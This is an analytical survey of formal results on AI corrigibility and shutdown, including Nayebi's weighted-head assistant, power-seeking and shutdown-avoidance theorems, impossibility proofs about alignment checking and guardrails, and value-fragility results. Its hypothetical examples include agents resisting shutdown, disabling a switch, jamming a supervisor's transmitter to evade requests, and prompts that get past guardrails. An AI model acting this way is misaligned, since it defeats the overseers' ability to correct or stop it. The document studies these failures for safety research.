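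| U₃, truthfulness | Whether every message is true | +1 or −1 |
| U₄, low impact | The average change in a list of other things worth preserving | −1 to 0 |
| U₅, task | The ordinary usefulness of the outcome | −B to B |

The low-impact head adapts an earlier method, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of unrelated goals. The assistant maximises a weighted sum, α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅. They also have to satisfy three conditions:

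- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅

In the last condition, c_min is the mildest penalty, short of zero, that the low-impact head can give.

The first condition comes from changing any policy that sometimes acts without waiting so that it waits instead. The deference head goes from −1 to +1, a gain of 2α₁. At worst, truthfulness falls from +1 to −1, low impact from 0 to −1, and the task from B to −B, for a total loss of 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅. The condition makes the gain larger than the loss, so a policy that sometimes fails to wait cannot be optimal. The switch-access head adds no loss because waiting never damages the switch in this model. The other two conditions come from replacing lies with true messages, and then high-impact messages with harmless ones.

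Let B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, with weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting gains 20 and loses at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19, which leaves a margin of 1. Telling the truth gains 12 and loses at most 7, for a margin of 5. Avoiding the mildest high-impact choice gains 2.5 and loses at most 2, for a margin of 0.5. All three margins are positive, so by the exact theorem every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum, and is as useful as it can be within those limits.

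This holds for any human, rational or not, and however the information is divided. If we scale the payoffs in the file example to fit, Nayebi's assistant always waits. If it also stays silent, the human's average payoff is 1, although 7/4 was possible. It can raise that average to 2 by truthfully reporting the type of code.

The theorem is less surprising than the off-switch result because its conclusion is largely built into the first head. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived waiting from a goal that does not mention it. Nayebi's assistant waits because waiting earns the largest reward, and the proof shows that nothing else in the sum can outweigh that reward. The advantage of Nayebi's design is that the assistant keeps this incentive as it learns, so it still waits for a supervisor who errs constantly even when it is 99.9 percent sure it is right.

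The proof also depends on B, the limit on usefulness. If we raise B from 1 to 5 and keep the same weights, the first margin falls from 1 to −7 and the proof no longer works. Under a strict ranking of priorities, no amount of usefulness could make up for failing to wait, but weights can have this effect only while usefulness is capped. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities that rank priorities strictly (here called "non-Archimedean").

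### When the rewards are only approximately right

A real system would have to learn the heads from data, and its planner would not find the perfect policy. Nayebi's second theorem allows for both. Let ε_model be the largest difference, over all possible histories of the round, between the learned total and the true one. Let ε_ctrl be the amount by which the assistant's policy falls short of the best policy. The probability that the assistant fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most C × ε, where

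ε = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model

and C is the sum of the reciprocals of the three margins. In our example C = 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5 = 3.2, so keeping the chance of failure below 1 percent requires ε to be no more than about 0.003.

That figure is hard to meet, because even with a perfect planner, ε_model has to stay below about 0.0008 on a total that can range from −30 to 17. If every head can be off by the same amount and the weights are exact, each head must be accurate to within about 0.00003. Wider gaps between the weights help only a little. Weights of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1 reduce C to 0.4, but they also magnify errors in the heads, so each head must still be accurate to within 0.00006.

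The larger problem is that ε_model is a maximum. The abstract describes heads learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a bound on the error for every history, including histories nobody has seen. Suppose the truthfulness head labels messages correctly except in one history in a million, where it scores a lie as the truth. Averaged equally over all histories, its mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but its maximum error is 2, which becomes 12 after weighting. The theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure is then 154, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

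A finite test set cannot rule out such a history unless it contains every possible history. Even a rare mistake may matter often, because the assistant searches for policies with a high learned score and may find one that produces a lie scored as the truth. A guarantee based on the average error would require showing that the assistant's choices don't make these histories common.

The theorem also, oddly, measures the planner's shortfall ε_ctrl on the true utility, so ε_ctrl already includes any harm caused by mistakes in the heads. As stated, the bound would therefore hold without the 4ε_model term. But measuring this shortfall requires having the true utility. Engineers who measure it on the learned utility instead have to add 2ε_model to cover the difference, so they still need the maximum.

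Under the vigilance and caution assumptions of Carey and Everitt, the theorem also implies that the human's expected task utility is at least −BCε. With the numbers above and ε = 0.003, the human's expected loss is at most about 0.01.

### Several rounds

Nayebi's third theorem extends the guarantee to an assistant that acts over T rounds and can create other agents. The assistant must still get approval for each action, so a robot ten steps from its target would ask ten times. The new difficulty is that misbehaving now might pay off later. To exclude this, each margin has to exceed everything that could happen in later rounds, which the proof puts at

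ε₀ = 2B_max γ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and B_max is the largest possible size of one round's total.

With our weights, B_max is 30 and the smallest margin is 0.5. The condition holds only if γ is below about 0.008, so the next round must count for less than 1 percent of the current one. The warehouse robot had γ = 0.95, which gives ε₀ = 1,140.

Better weights cannot close this gap. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for any γ below 1/3 when c_min is −1, and the paper's formula gives a limit of 0.2 when c_min is −0.5. These limits look too high. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all larger than α₄, so B_max is more than four times α₄, while the third margin is smaller than |c_min| × α₄. γ must therefore be below 1/9 when c_min is −1 and below 1/17 when it is −0.5. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but does not work out how to clip later rewards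 without also shrinking the margins.

The bound on failure also loosens quickly as the number of rounds grows. It is proportional to the error times the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, which has one term for each round. The bound grows this way because a mistake in a late round reduces the assistant's discounted reward very little, so a slightly imperfect planner may make many such mistakes. With γ = 0.005, a 1 percent bound requires a total error of about 0.000007 for two rounds and 0.00000004 for three. For the ten-step walk to the target, it requires about 3 × 10⁻²⁴.

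Two other parts of the theorem are weak. The first concerns a meter, running from 0 to 1, that represents the gradual loss of human control. If the assistant never fails, the chance that the meter passes λ at some point in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.5 and ten rounds, this bound is 98.8 percent. The second part guarantees that the human benefits overall if g, the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure, is at least B. Since B is the highest possible utility, this condition can hold only if every round goes as well as possible, and even then the formula allows no error.

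The theorem defines creating a new agent as creating one with the same five heads, so the new agent is corrigible by definition. The theorem does not cover an agent that an attacker has altered, and Nayebi proves separately that no general procedure can decide whether such an agent will ever misbehave.

Nayebi has since become more cautious about applying the design. The first version, from July 2025, called the design the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility and proposed a way to estimate each head in a language model, such as using the probability of a stop token for deference and factual-accuracy tests for truthfulness. The November 2025 revision instead calls it a "complete formal solution". A workshop version, published in February 2026, says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs" and leaves learning the heads to future work. Neither the first version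 nor the workshop version reports an experiment.

The workshop version repairs some of the definitions. The low-impact head originally compared the world after the assistant's move with the world before it, so changes caused by others could count against the assistant. Nayebi now compares the world after the move with what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. Very mild penalties are also a problem, because a c_min of −0.01 would force α₄ to be more than 200 times α₅. One remedy in the paper rounds every penalty up to a minimum size, and another ignores penalties below a threshold. The second makes the proof easier by permitting small impacts, so someone would have to check that many small impacts don't add up to a large one.

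### Sorting the assumptions

These theorems rest on three very different kinds of assumptions. Some are simplifications that a more elaborate model could drop. Others are conditions that engineers could measure in a particular warehouse. The rest describe problems that someone would have to solve before the theorem applied to anything.

| Assumption | Where it matters | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| There is only one decision | Off-switch game, both versions; Nayebi's first two theorems | Simplification |
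| Both players know the rules and the starting probabilities | Off-switch game, both versions | Simplification |
| Asking costs next to nothing | Off-switch game, both versions | Measurable |
| The human errs less often than the robot would | Original off-switch game | Measurable |
| The human knows whatever the robot knows | Original off-switch game | Measurable in part |
| The robot's goal is the human's utility | Off-switch game, both versions | Assumed solved |
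| A function can tell whether any message is true | Nayebi | Assumed solved |
| The list of things to preserve covers what matters | Nayebi | Assumed solved |
| The learned heads are nearly right on every history | Nayebi's second and third theorems | Assumed solved |
| New agents inherit the heads | Nayebi's third theorem | Assumed solved |

A simplifying assumption is safe to ignore only after someone has dropped it and found that the result still holds. The assumption that the human has full knowledge looked like a harmless simplification until Garber and colleagues removed it and the conclusion changed. Limiting the game to one decision also looks harmless, but over several rounds Nayebi's guarantee holds only if the assistant gives the future very little weight.

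A theorem can be most useful to an engineer through its measurable conditions, because they specify what to measure and how good the figure has to be. A robot that is 99 percent sure will wait only if the supervisor errs less than 1 percent of the time. If auditors check 299 independent decisions and find no mistakes, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. That result would apply to decisions like the ones they checked, but would be little guide to errors on an unfamiliar crate, where the supervisor's judgement matters most.

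The most serious problem that the proof assumes solved is how to give the robot the right goal, which is most of the alignment problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot designed to serve the human, so their theorem cannot be evidence that a trained robot does so. It shows that an agent with the right goal and the right uncertainty would accept shutdown from a reliable human.

Nayebi replaces that problem with several smaller ones, and this is progress for the first two heads. The designers can check a log to see whether a robot waited, and they can test each week whether its switch still works. Truthfulness and low impact are much harder, since the designers would have to judge every message and every side effect correctly, including those no one has thought of yet.

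## Proofs of impossibility and of default misbehaviour

Several impossibility theorems, including Nayebi's proof that no general procedure can check an agent altered by an attacker, hold only for the agents, checkers or goals they describe. An engineer may be dealing with different ones, so the theorems do not prove that safe AI is impossible.

### No algorithm can check every program

The most general result is Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953. It covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on what a program does. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. Safety, on most definitions, is a property of this kind. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as being under 100 lines long, which a computer can easily check.

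The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. Suppose we had a perfect safety checker for warehouse robots. For any program M, we could build a robot that stands still while it runs M and presses the disabling button if M finishes. This robot is unsafe if M finishes and safe if M runs forever, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since no algorithm can do that, no such checker exists. Nayebi's proof uses the same construction, with an agent that idles until a program finishes and then takes one forbidden action.

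The theorem rules out a checker that handles every program, including programs nobody would build. It does not rule out a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" and is right whenever it gives a definite answer, or a proof about one particular robot. If a robot's software has no command for pressing the button, a short proof shows that the software never gives that command, whatever else it does.

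Even so, in any sound proof system, some safe programs have no proof of safety. If every safe program had one, we could determine whether any program is safe by running it while searching through all possible proofs. An unsafe program would eventually misbehave, and we would eventually find the proof for a safe one. It is therefore risky to build a robot first and look for a proof afterwards.

### Machines that halt and machines that rewrite themselves

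Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume a "judge" function that approves or rejects each pair of input and output. Designers would start with a few components that provably satisfy the judge and combine them only in ways that preserve this property. They could still build infinitely many systems this way.

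Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt. An ordinary feed-forward neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations. If its input has L bits, one could in principle test all 2^L inputs, but for 300 bits that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ tests. A faster method, which works whatever the network has learned, is to run the judge on each output and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one.

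In the warehouse, it is easy to write a filter that blocks the command to press the button, but one that stops the robot pushing a crate in front of the supervisor would have to predict the consequences of every movement. Standing still is not always a harmless substitute either, as in the case of the robot holding up a shelf. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

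An agent built on a language model may call the model repeatedly with no guarantee of stopping, so the paper proposes a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. The title of the 2025 journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, overstates the result. Suppose a robot receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and presses the button if M has finished by then. This robot always halts, but it is safe for every n only if M never finishes, so no algorithm can check all robots of this type. Exhaustive checking requires a limit on the size of the inputs as well as on the number of steps.

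Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that one can check a single finite system, though perhaps not in any practical amount of time. The objection is that a system able to improve itself will soon be a different system. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the change leaves its safety status as it was. The theorem has three conditions:

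- A program that never responds counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- Programs that behave identically have successors that behave identically.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping one's safety status under the rule.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This does not follow, because the theorem covers programs whose present status is unknown, whereas the conclusion is about programs we know are safe now. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the modification deletes every answer except the one to input 0. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program keeps its status after the modification. But if we know that a program is safe now, we also know that the modified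 program will be unsafe.

Certification can also remain valid while behaviour keeps changing. If a fixed filter blocks a robot's button command, the robot could rewrite its route planner every night for ever, and the proof that it never gives that command would still hold. Gumbau Mezquita grants that limiting a system to permitted changes can take it outside the theorem, though the system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. The practical question is how much it would lose, and neither side has measured this.

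A simpler example supports part of the worry. Suppose a robot is safe tonight, runs one more step of a program M each night, and rewrites itself to press the button if M ever finishes. Checking whether the robot is safe on any one night is easy, but no algorithm can tell, for every M, whether the robot will stay safe forever.

Gumbau Mezquita has two further arguments against finite checking. One uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences true in every finite structure. Therefore, no general method can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. But an engineer needs to prove only one sentence, and can show that a robot without a button command never presses the button, whatever the size of the board.

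The other argument starts from the fact that a system can pass any finite set of tests and still misbehave on other inputs. Gumbau Mezquita extends this limit to every checker that finishes in finite time, but a checker that reads the code can cover infinitely many inputs with one short proof. For the same reason, a supervisor need not be as general as the system it supervises, though Gumbau Mezquita argues that it must be. If the system has to supply a proof with each change, a small fixed program can check the proof. The checker will reject safe changes whose proofs are too long, a drawback the paper does mention.

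### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi makes the problem decidable by asking only whether an agent could violate corrigibility within its first H steps. The first version of the paper states that a randomised algorithm can quickly decide whether the chance of such a violation is zero, without exposing the system's weights or its users' logs.

A method for checking whether an agent can ever misbehave is unlikely to be fast for every agent. Suppose an agent draws 40 random bits and misbehaves only if they match a hidden code, which happens about once in a trillion runs. A million test runs would have less than one chance in a million of catching it. Reading the agent's program might help in this case, but a method that was fast for every agent would also solve the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any setting of some yes-or-no variables makes a given formula true. We could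 build an agent that guesses a setting at random and misbehaves if it makes the formula true, then use the method to check whether that agent can ever misbehave. Computer scientists generally believe that no fast solution to the satisfiability problem exists.

Sampling can still show that violations within the first H steps are rare, but not that their chance is zero.

### A proof about guardrails

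In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that "no finite set of guardrails" can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from answering harmful requests, and an adversarial prompt is a message designed to get past them. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the agency, wrote the proof. His paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules rich enough to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

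Vassilev's main theorem is that for every checker there is a truth about forbidden prompts that the checker cannot verify. This truth is that every program that prints a certain prompt x is longer than n bits, where n is large. If the checker could verify a statement of this kind, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found a prompt with a verified proof, and then print that prompt. The program would be shorter than n bits, because the only part of it that grows is the number n, and even a billion takes only 30 binary digits to write. This would contradict the verified statement that every program that prints the prompt is longer than n bits.

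That argument is sound for infinitely many possible prompts, but the theorem does not establish the result that NIST announced. A guardrail only has to identify x as forbidden, not determine how long a program must be to print it, and Vassilev takes x from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that accepted only 100 harmless prompts from a fixed list would stop every attack, although it could not prove the statement about program lengths either.

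The announcement's advice is to keep looking for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to recover when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible even without the proof. Vassilev cites research from 2025 in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded nearly every time, and that research supports the advice better than the theorem does.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use Gödel's idea more carefully. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is safe. They call it an AGI if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. No system can have all three properties under these definitions.

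In the simplest version of the proof, a program G queries the system on whether G always finishes, and loops forever if the answer is yes. A safe system cannot answer yes, so G finishes. Anyone who assumes the system is safe can prove this, but the system can never give the right answer. The result is correct but relies on a very demanding definition of AGI. In this example, safety only prevents the system from answering one puzzle about itself.

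### Agreeing on many objectives

Even a perfect checker would need a description of what people want. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication is needed to convey values. N parties, some human and some artificial, consider M objectives, each scoring every state of the world between 0 and 1. They start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other on every objective.

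In the worst case, any method needs on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. Twice as many objectives need twice as much communication, and twice as many parties need four times as much. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that people should settle on a small set.

The formula alone does not support so strong a conclusion. For 1,000 objectives, 100 parties and ε = 0.01, it gives about 66 million bits if we ignore the unknown constant factor. This is about 8 megabytes, less than many phone videos. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, which could happen if it grows with the number of possible states.

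A second bound is more worrying. It covers methods in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the parties first construct a shared starting belief. The worst-case cost is then on the order of

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)),

where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the initial beliefs are. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, so these methods could be hopeless there. But this is a result about the hardest cases for one class of methods, and a warehouse in which only a few facts matter may be much easier.

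Nayebi also describes a procedure that always reaches agreement, so agreement is possible and these results concern the resources it requires. Agreement is also not the same as value alignment, because a robot and its supervisor could expect the same score on every objective while the robot pursued something else.

### Passing a check and then optimising harder

Even if the robot pursues the values it has learned, those values may be slightly wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask what happens when an agent with nearly correct values becomes very good at getting what it values. A function f measures how much people value each state of the world, and a function g measures how much the agent values it. The agent passes an alignment check if g is close enough to f, and then optimises the world for g with power k. As k grows, the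 agent becomes almost certain to reach states where g is near its maximum. The paper calls g catastrophic if this drives the expected value of f to its minimum, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

In the finite model, the check limits the fraction of states on which f and g differ. Suppose people's scores vary between states and never reach the maximum of 1. Then a catastrophic g can pass any check that allows even one error, because that error can give the worst state a score of 1.

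Suppose the warehouse robot chooses among 1,000 delivery plans. People value 899 of them at 0.2, 100 at 0.9, and one, which injures somebody, at 0. The robot values the plans the same way, except that it values the harmful one at 1, so its values are correct for 99.9 percent of plans. It chooses each plan with probability proportional to e^(k × g), which is one of the paper's optimisers.

| Optimising power k | Chance of the injurious plan | Expected value to people |
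|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 0.004 |

More power makes the robot much more useful up to k = 10, and a designer who stopped testing there would probably expect it to keep improving.

A catastrophic g requires more errors when some states are perfect. If people valued the 100 good plans at 1, a catastrophic g would need 101 errors, since it would have to rate all 100 too low and the injurious plan too high. But with only the original error, the injurious plan would still tie for first place, and a very powerful robot of this kind would choose it about once in 101 attempts.

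Cross and colleagues prove that, in a continuous world, catastrophic values can pass any check that allows some error, however strict. They prove this by adding a tall spike at the worst point of f, thin enough that random sampling will hardly ever find it.

A third model requires the agent to care about everything that people care about, but lets it weigh these things differently. For example, a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. In general, this model allows a bad outcome if people would dislike some state in which any improvement in one thing they care about would make another worse.

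These theorems show that catastrophic values can pass the check, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the spike in their proof is not a natural function. They also suggest limiting how hard an agent optimises, for instance with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options. If the warehouse robot picked at random from its top 100 plans, it would choose the injurious one 1 percent of the time, and its expected value to people would be 0.89, slightly better than at k = 10 with the same mistaken values.

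### Counting the goals that favour staying on

To estimate how likely a bad goal is, we need an assumption about which goals training produces. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its behaviour in training. They build on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021, 2022) showing that most reward functions give an agent reason to seek power. Power here means roughly the ability to keep many options open, which an agent loses when it is shut down.

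Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 theorem compares all the ways of distributing the same rewards among the states. Suppose that whenever a distribution makes an agent shut down, n different swaps of rewards would make it carry on, and that no two of these swaps ever lead to the same new distribution. Then the distributions that favour carrying on outnumber those that favour shutdown by at least n to 1.

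Krakovna and Kramar apply this to a trained agent in an unfamiliar state, where it can shut down or go on to other states. Training never reached these states, so any assignment of rewards to them fits the training equally well. The agent collects the shutdown reward once, but it can collect the rewards of some other states repeatedly. If shutdown is the best choice, its reward must therefore be higher than theirs, and swapping it with one of theirs makes continuing the better choice. With n such states and a discount factor close enough to 1, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the possible reward assignments.

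Suppose the warehouse robot can shut down or go to one of three new shelves and stay there, and the four rewards are 100, 3, 2 and 1 in an unknown order. With γ = 0.95, staying at a shelf is worth 20 times its reward. Shutdown is the best choice only if it has the reward of 100, which is true in 6 of the 24 possible orders. The robot therefore avoids shutdown in 75 percent of the orders, which is exactly n/(n + 1) for n = 3 new shelves.

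The agent is more likely to stay on only because there are three shelves, not because it is averse to shutdown. It is just as unlikely to choose any particular shelf. The result also depends on the sign of the rewards. If all four are negative, shutdown is the best choice in 18 of the 24 orders, because it ends the losses. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative.

Krakovna and Kramar cite Turner's 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, for the point that a trained agent may not learn to optimise its training reward. The theorems about most reward functions would then not directly predict what the agent does. Krakovna and Kramar respond by considering every goal that fits the training behaviour, but they also assume that the agent learns a goal.

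Thorstad disputes the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if they have never seen one. If the goals were equally likely, accepting shutdown in 50 training corridors would not make a robot any more likely to accept it in a new one, provided it could not return to the old ones. That is hard to believe of modern networks, which generalise from similar cases.

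Krakovna and Kramar call the assumption a simplification and would like to see it relaxed. The figure of n/(n + 1) no longer follows without it, but dropping it doesn't tell us what a trained agent will do instead. Thorstad accepts that we might worry if training includes few shutdown requests, since the agent would then have little relevant experience to generalise from.

### Thornley's theorem

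Thornley's 2024 theorem needs no assumption about which goals are likely. Thorstad sets out its six conditions, which are about how an agent forms and acts on its preferences:

1. Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
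4. It does not mind probability moving between outcomes that it ranks equally.
5. It predicts its own later choices and uses them to decide what to do now.
6. It does not care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button, only about what happens as a result.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it.

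Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone presses the button if the agent does not interfere, a 10 percent chance if it tries to prevent the press, and a 90 percent chance if it tries to cause it. An agent that prefers to stay on can raise its chance of staying on from 50 to 90 percent by trying to prevent the press. By the third condition it prefers the higher chance, and by the sixth it has no preference against interfering. The argument does not depend on adding up rewards, so it covers many agents besides those that maximise expected reward.

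To avoid this result, a designer has to violate one of the conditions or remove the preference. Nayebi's assistant violates the sixth condition, since its largest reward depends on whether it waits for the human. Thornley's own training method aims to produce agents with no preference between longer and shorter runs, with some loss of performance.

Nayebi argues for separate heads with another impossibility result, that no single reward can make an agent meet all five of the 2015 conditions in every environment of a certain class. But each of these environments includes catastrophes that earn a positive reward and an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one, so it is no surprise that a reward-maximising agent misbehaves there. Nayebi's assistant also maximises a single number, the weighted sum of its heads, so the result seems to apply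 to it as well. If the assistant is safer in other environments, that is because of what its heads reward and not because they are separate.

### From resisting shutdown to catastrophe

Writers who think AI threatens human survival use these theorems to answer the objection that people could turn a dangerous system off. Thorstad replies that this answer needs premises beyond the theorems.

The informal argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself has a gap. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and an existential catastrophe would badly set back many goals. Preserving itself may therefore help with one goal without being the best choice overall. To predict resistance in the cases that matter, we would have to know which goals the agent has and how it weighs them.

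Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request gives the agent information about the risk of carrying on. Suppose the agent values carrying on at 10 normally and at −1,000 if this leads to a catastrophe, and it thinks the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 percent. Carrying on is then worth about 9. If an urgent request raises that probability to 5 percent, the value falls to about −40, and the agent should prefer to shut down. The robot in the off-switch game reasons the same way. An agent that respects people's wishes would also break Thornley's sixth condition, because it would care whether it had interfered with the button after someone asked it to stop.

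Thorstad anticipates the reply that future agents may badly misunderstand what people want, or hardly care, even after an emphatic warning. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what we want, or to train them not to interfere with their shutdown buttons. Thorstad answers that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient without causing a catastrophe after people have begged it to stop. The claim that agents would go that far needs a separate argument.

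This is a fair objection to using the theorems alone as an argument about human survival. But the point about information helps only if the agent's goal counts the catastrophe as a loss. If the agent values carrying on at 10 whatever happens to people, the request changes nothing. The central question is therefore whether training will produce agents that care enough about what happens to people, and neither Thornley's theorem nor Thorstad's reply answers it.

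The reply also doesn't cover agents that act before anyone makes a request. Thorstad's own definition rules out preventing shutdown requests, which an agent can do before one arrives. The warehouse robot that detours to the disabling button presses it before the supervisor makes any request, so it has had no warning to learn from.

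## Machine-checked proofs and the specifications they depend on

Most of the proofs described so far are ordinary mathematical writing, which readers have to check themselves. Such proofs can contain mistakes, and Nayebi's limits on the discount factor appear to be an example. Researchers can guard against mistakes by writing a proof in a formal language and checking every step with a program called a proof checker.

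### What a proof checker verifies

*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) recounts how the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof about a century ago. A proof is a sequence of formal statements. Each statement B must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, A and "if A then B", so checking the sequence does not require understanding it.

Lean and Rocq are widely used proof checkers. Each has a small core program that verifies the inferences in a proof. If that program is correct, it does not matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs therefore suits language models well. If a model makes up a step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

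In November 2026 Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, and six checkers have accepted it. Mathematicians can rely on it without reading it because the hypothesis itself is short and they agreed long ago on what it means.

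Checking a proof does not establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose the warehouse designers define obedience as "whenever the robot receives a shutdown request, it shuts down". A robot that jams the supervisor's transmitter never receives a request, so it meets the definition, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

Mismatches of this kind are common. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13 percent, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The rate can be much higher for software. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of programming tasks with specifications in Lean, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the benchmark's authors had accepted. This is partly because a task described in English can often be formalized in several defensible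 ways.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes two useful precautions. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The second precaution would be hard to copy for corrigibility, because researchers have no agreed definition of it to compare a new one with.

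### A utility theorem in Lean

Many researchers model agents as maximisers of expected utility, and a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 is one of the main reasons. It concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries, each of which gives every outcome a probability. The agent's preferences have to satisfy four conditions:

- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries.
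- **Transitivity.** If it likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, it likes p at least as much as r.
- **Continuity.** If q lies strictly between p and r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

We can then give each outcome x a number u(x) so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u.

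Suppose the warehouse robot prefers delivering its crate to being shut down, and prefers being shut down to injuring the supervisor. Set the utility of delivery at 1 and of injury at 0. If the robot is indifferent between being shut down for certain and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of delivery and a 10 percent chance of injury, shutdown has a utility of 0.9. The theorem also applies to a robot that ranks injury first, so it can show that an agent's preferences are consistent but not that they are good.

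*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem in Lean and presents the result as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, among other uses. The 1944 theorem is not in doubt, but the continuity axiom printed in the May 2025 paper differs from the usual one. For lotteries p, q and r, it also applies when p and q are equally good, provided that p is strictly better than r.

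Let p and q both be certain delivery, and let r be certain shutdown. The printed axiom requires some mixture of delivery and shutdown that the robot strictly prefers to certain delivery. Independence implies the opposite, since adding a chance of something worse makes a lottery worse. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both axioms, and for that agent the theorem is trivial, because assigning every outcome a utility of 0 represents its preferences.

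Lean does not flag the mistake, because a proof from overly strict axioms can still be valid. Trying an example is a good way to find it. Li reports checking that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but the printed code proves only independence. An attempt to prove continuity for the robot above would have failed. A simple fix is to make the axiom require p to be strictly better than q, and q strictly better than r.

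The paper also defines an AI with aligned preferences, which must meet a deference principle and a safety constraint. The explanation of the deference principle is sensible: if people prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r, the AI should prefer p to q. But the code swaps p and q in the condition. If the supervisor's preferences are complete and transitive, the code requires the AI to like p at least as much as q whenever the supervisor likes q at least as much as p, so an AI that reversed the supervisor's entire ranking would satisfy the principle.

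The safety constraint is meant to keep the AI away from catastrophes. It requires that, for any lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery the AI likes at least as much. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so the constraint excludes nothing.

This definition also includes the faulty continuity axiom, so it rules out every robot that has a preference, including the one with reversed preferences. Only an AI that is indifferent between delivering the crate and killing the supervisor meets the definition of alignment as printed.

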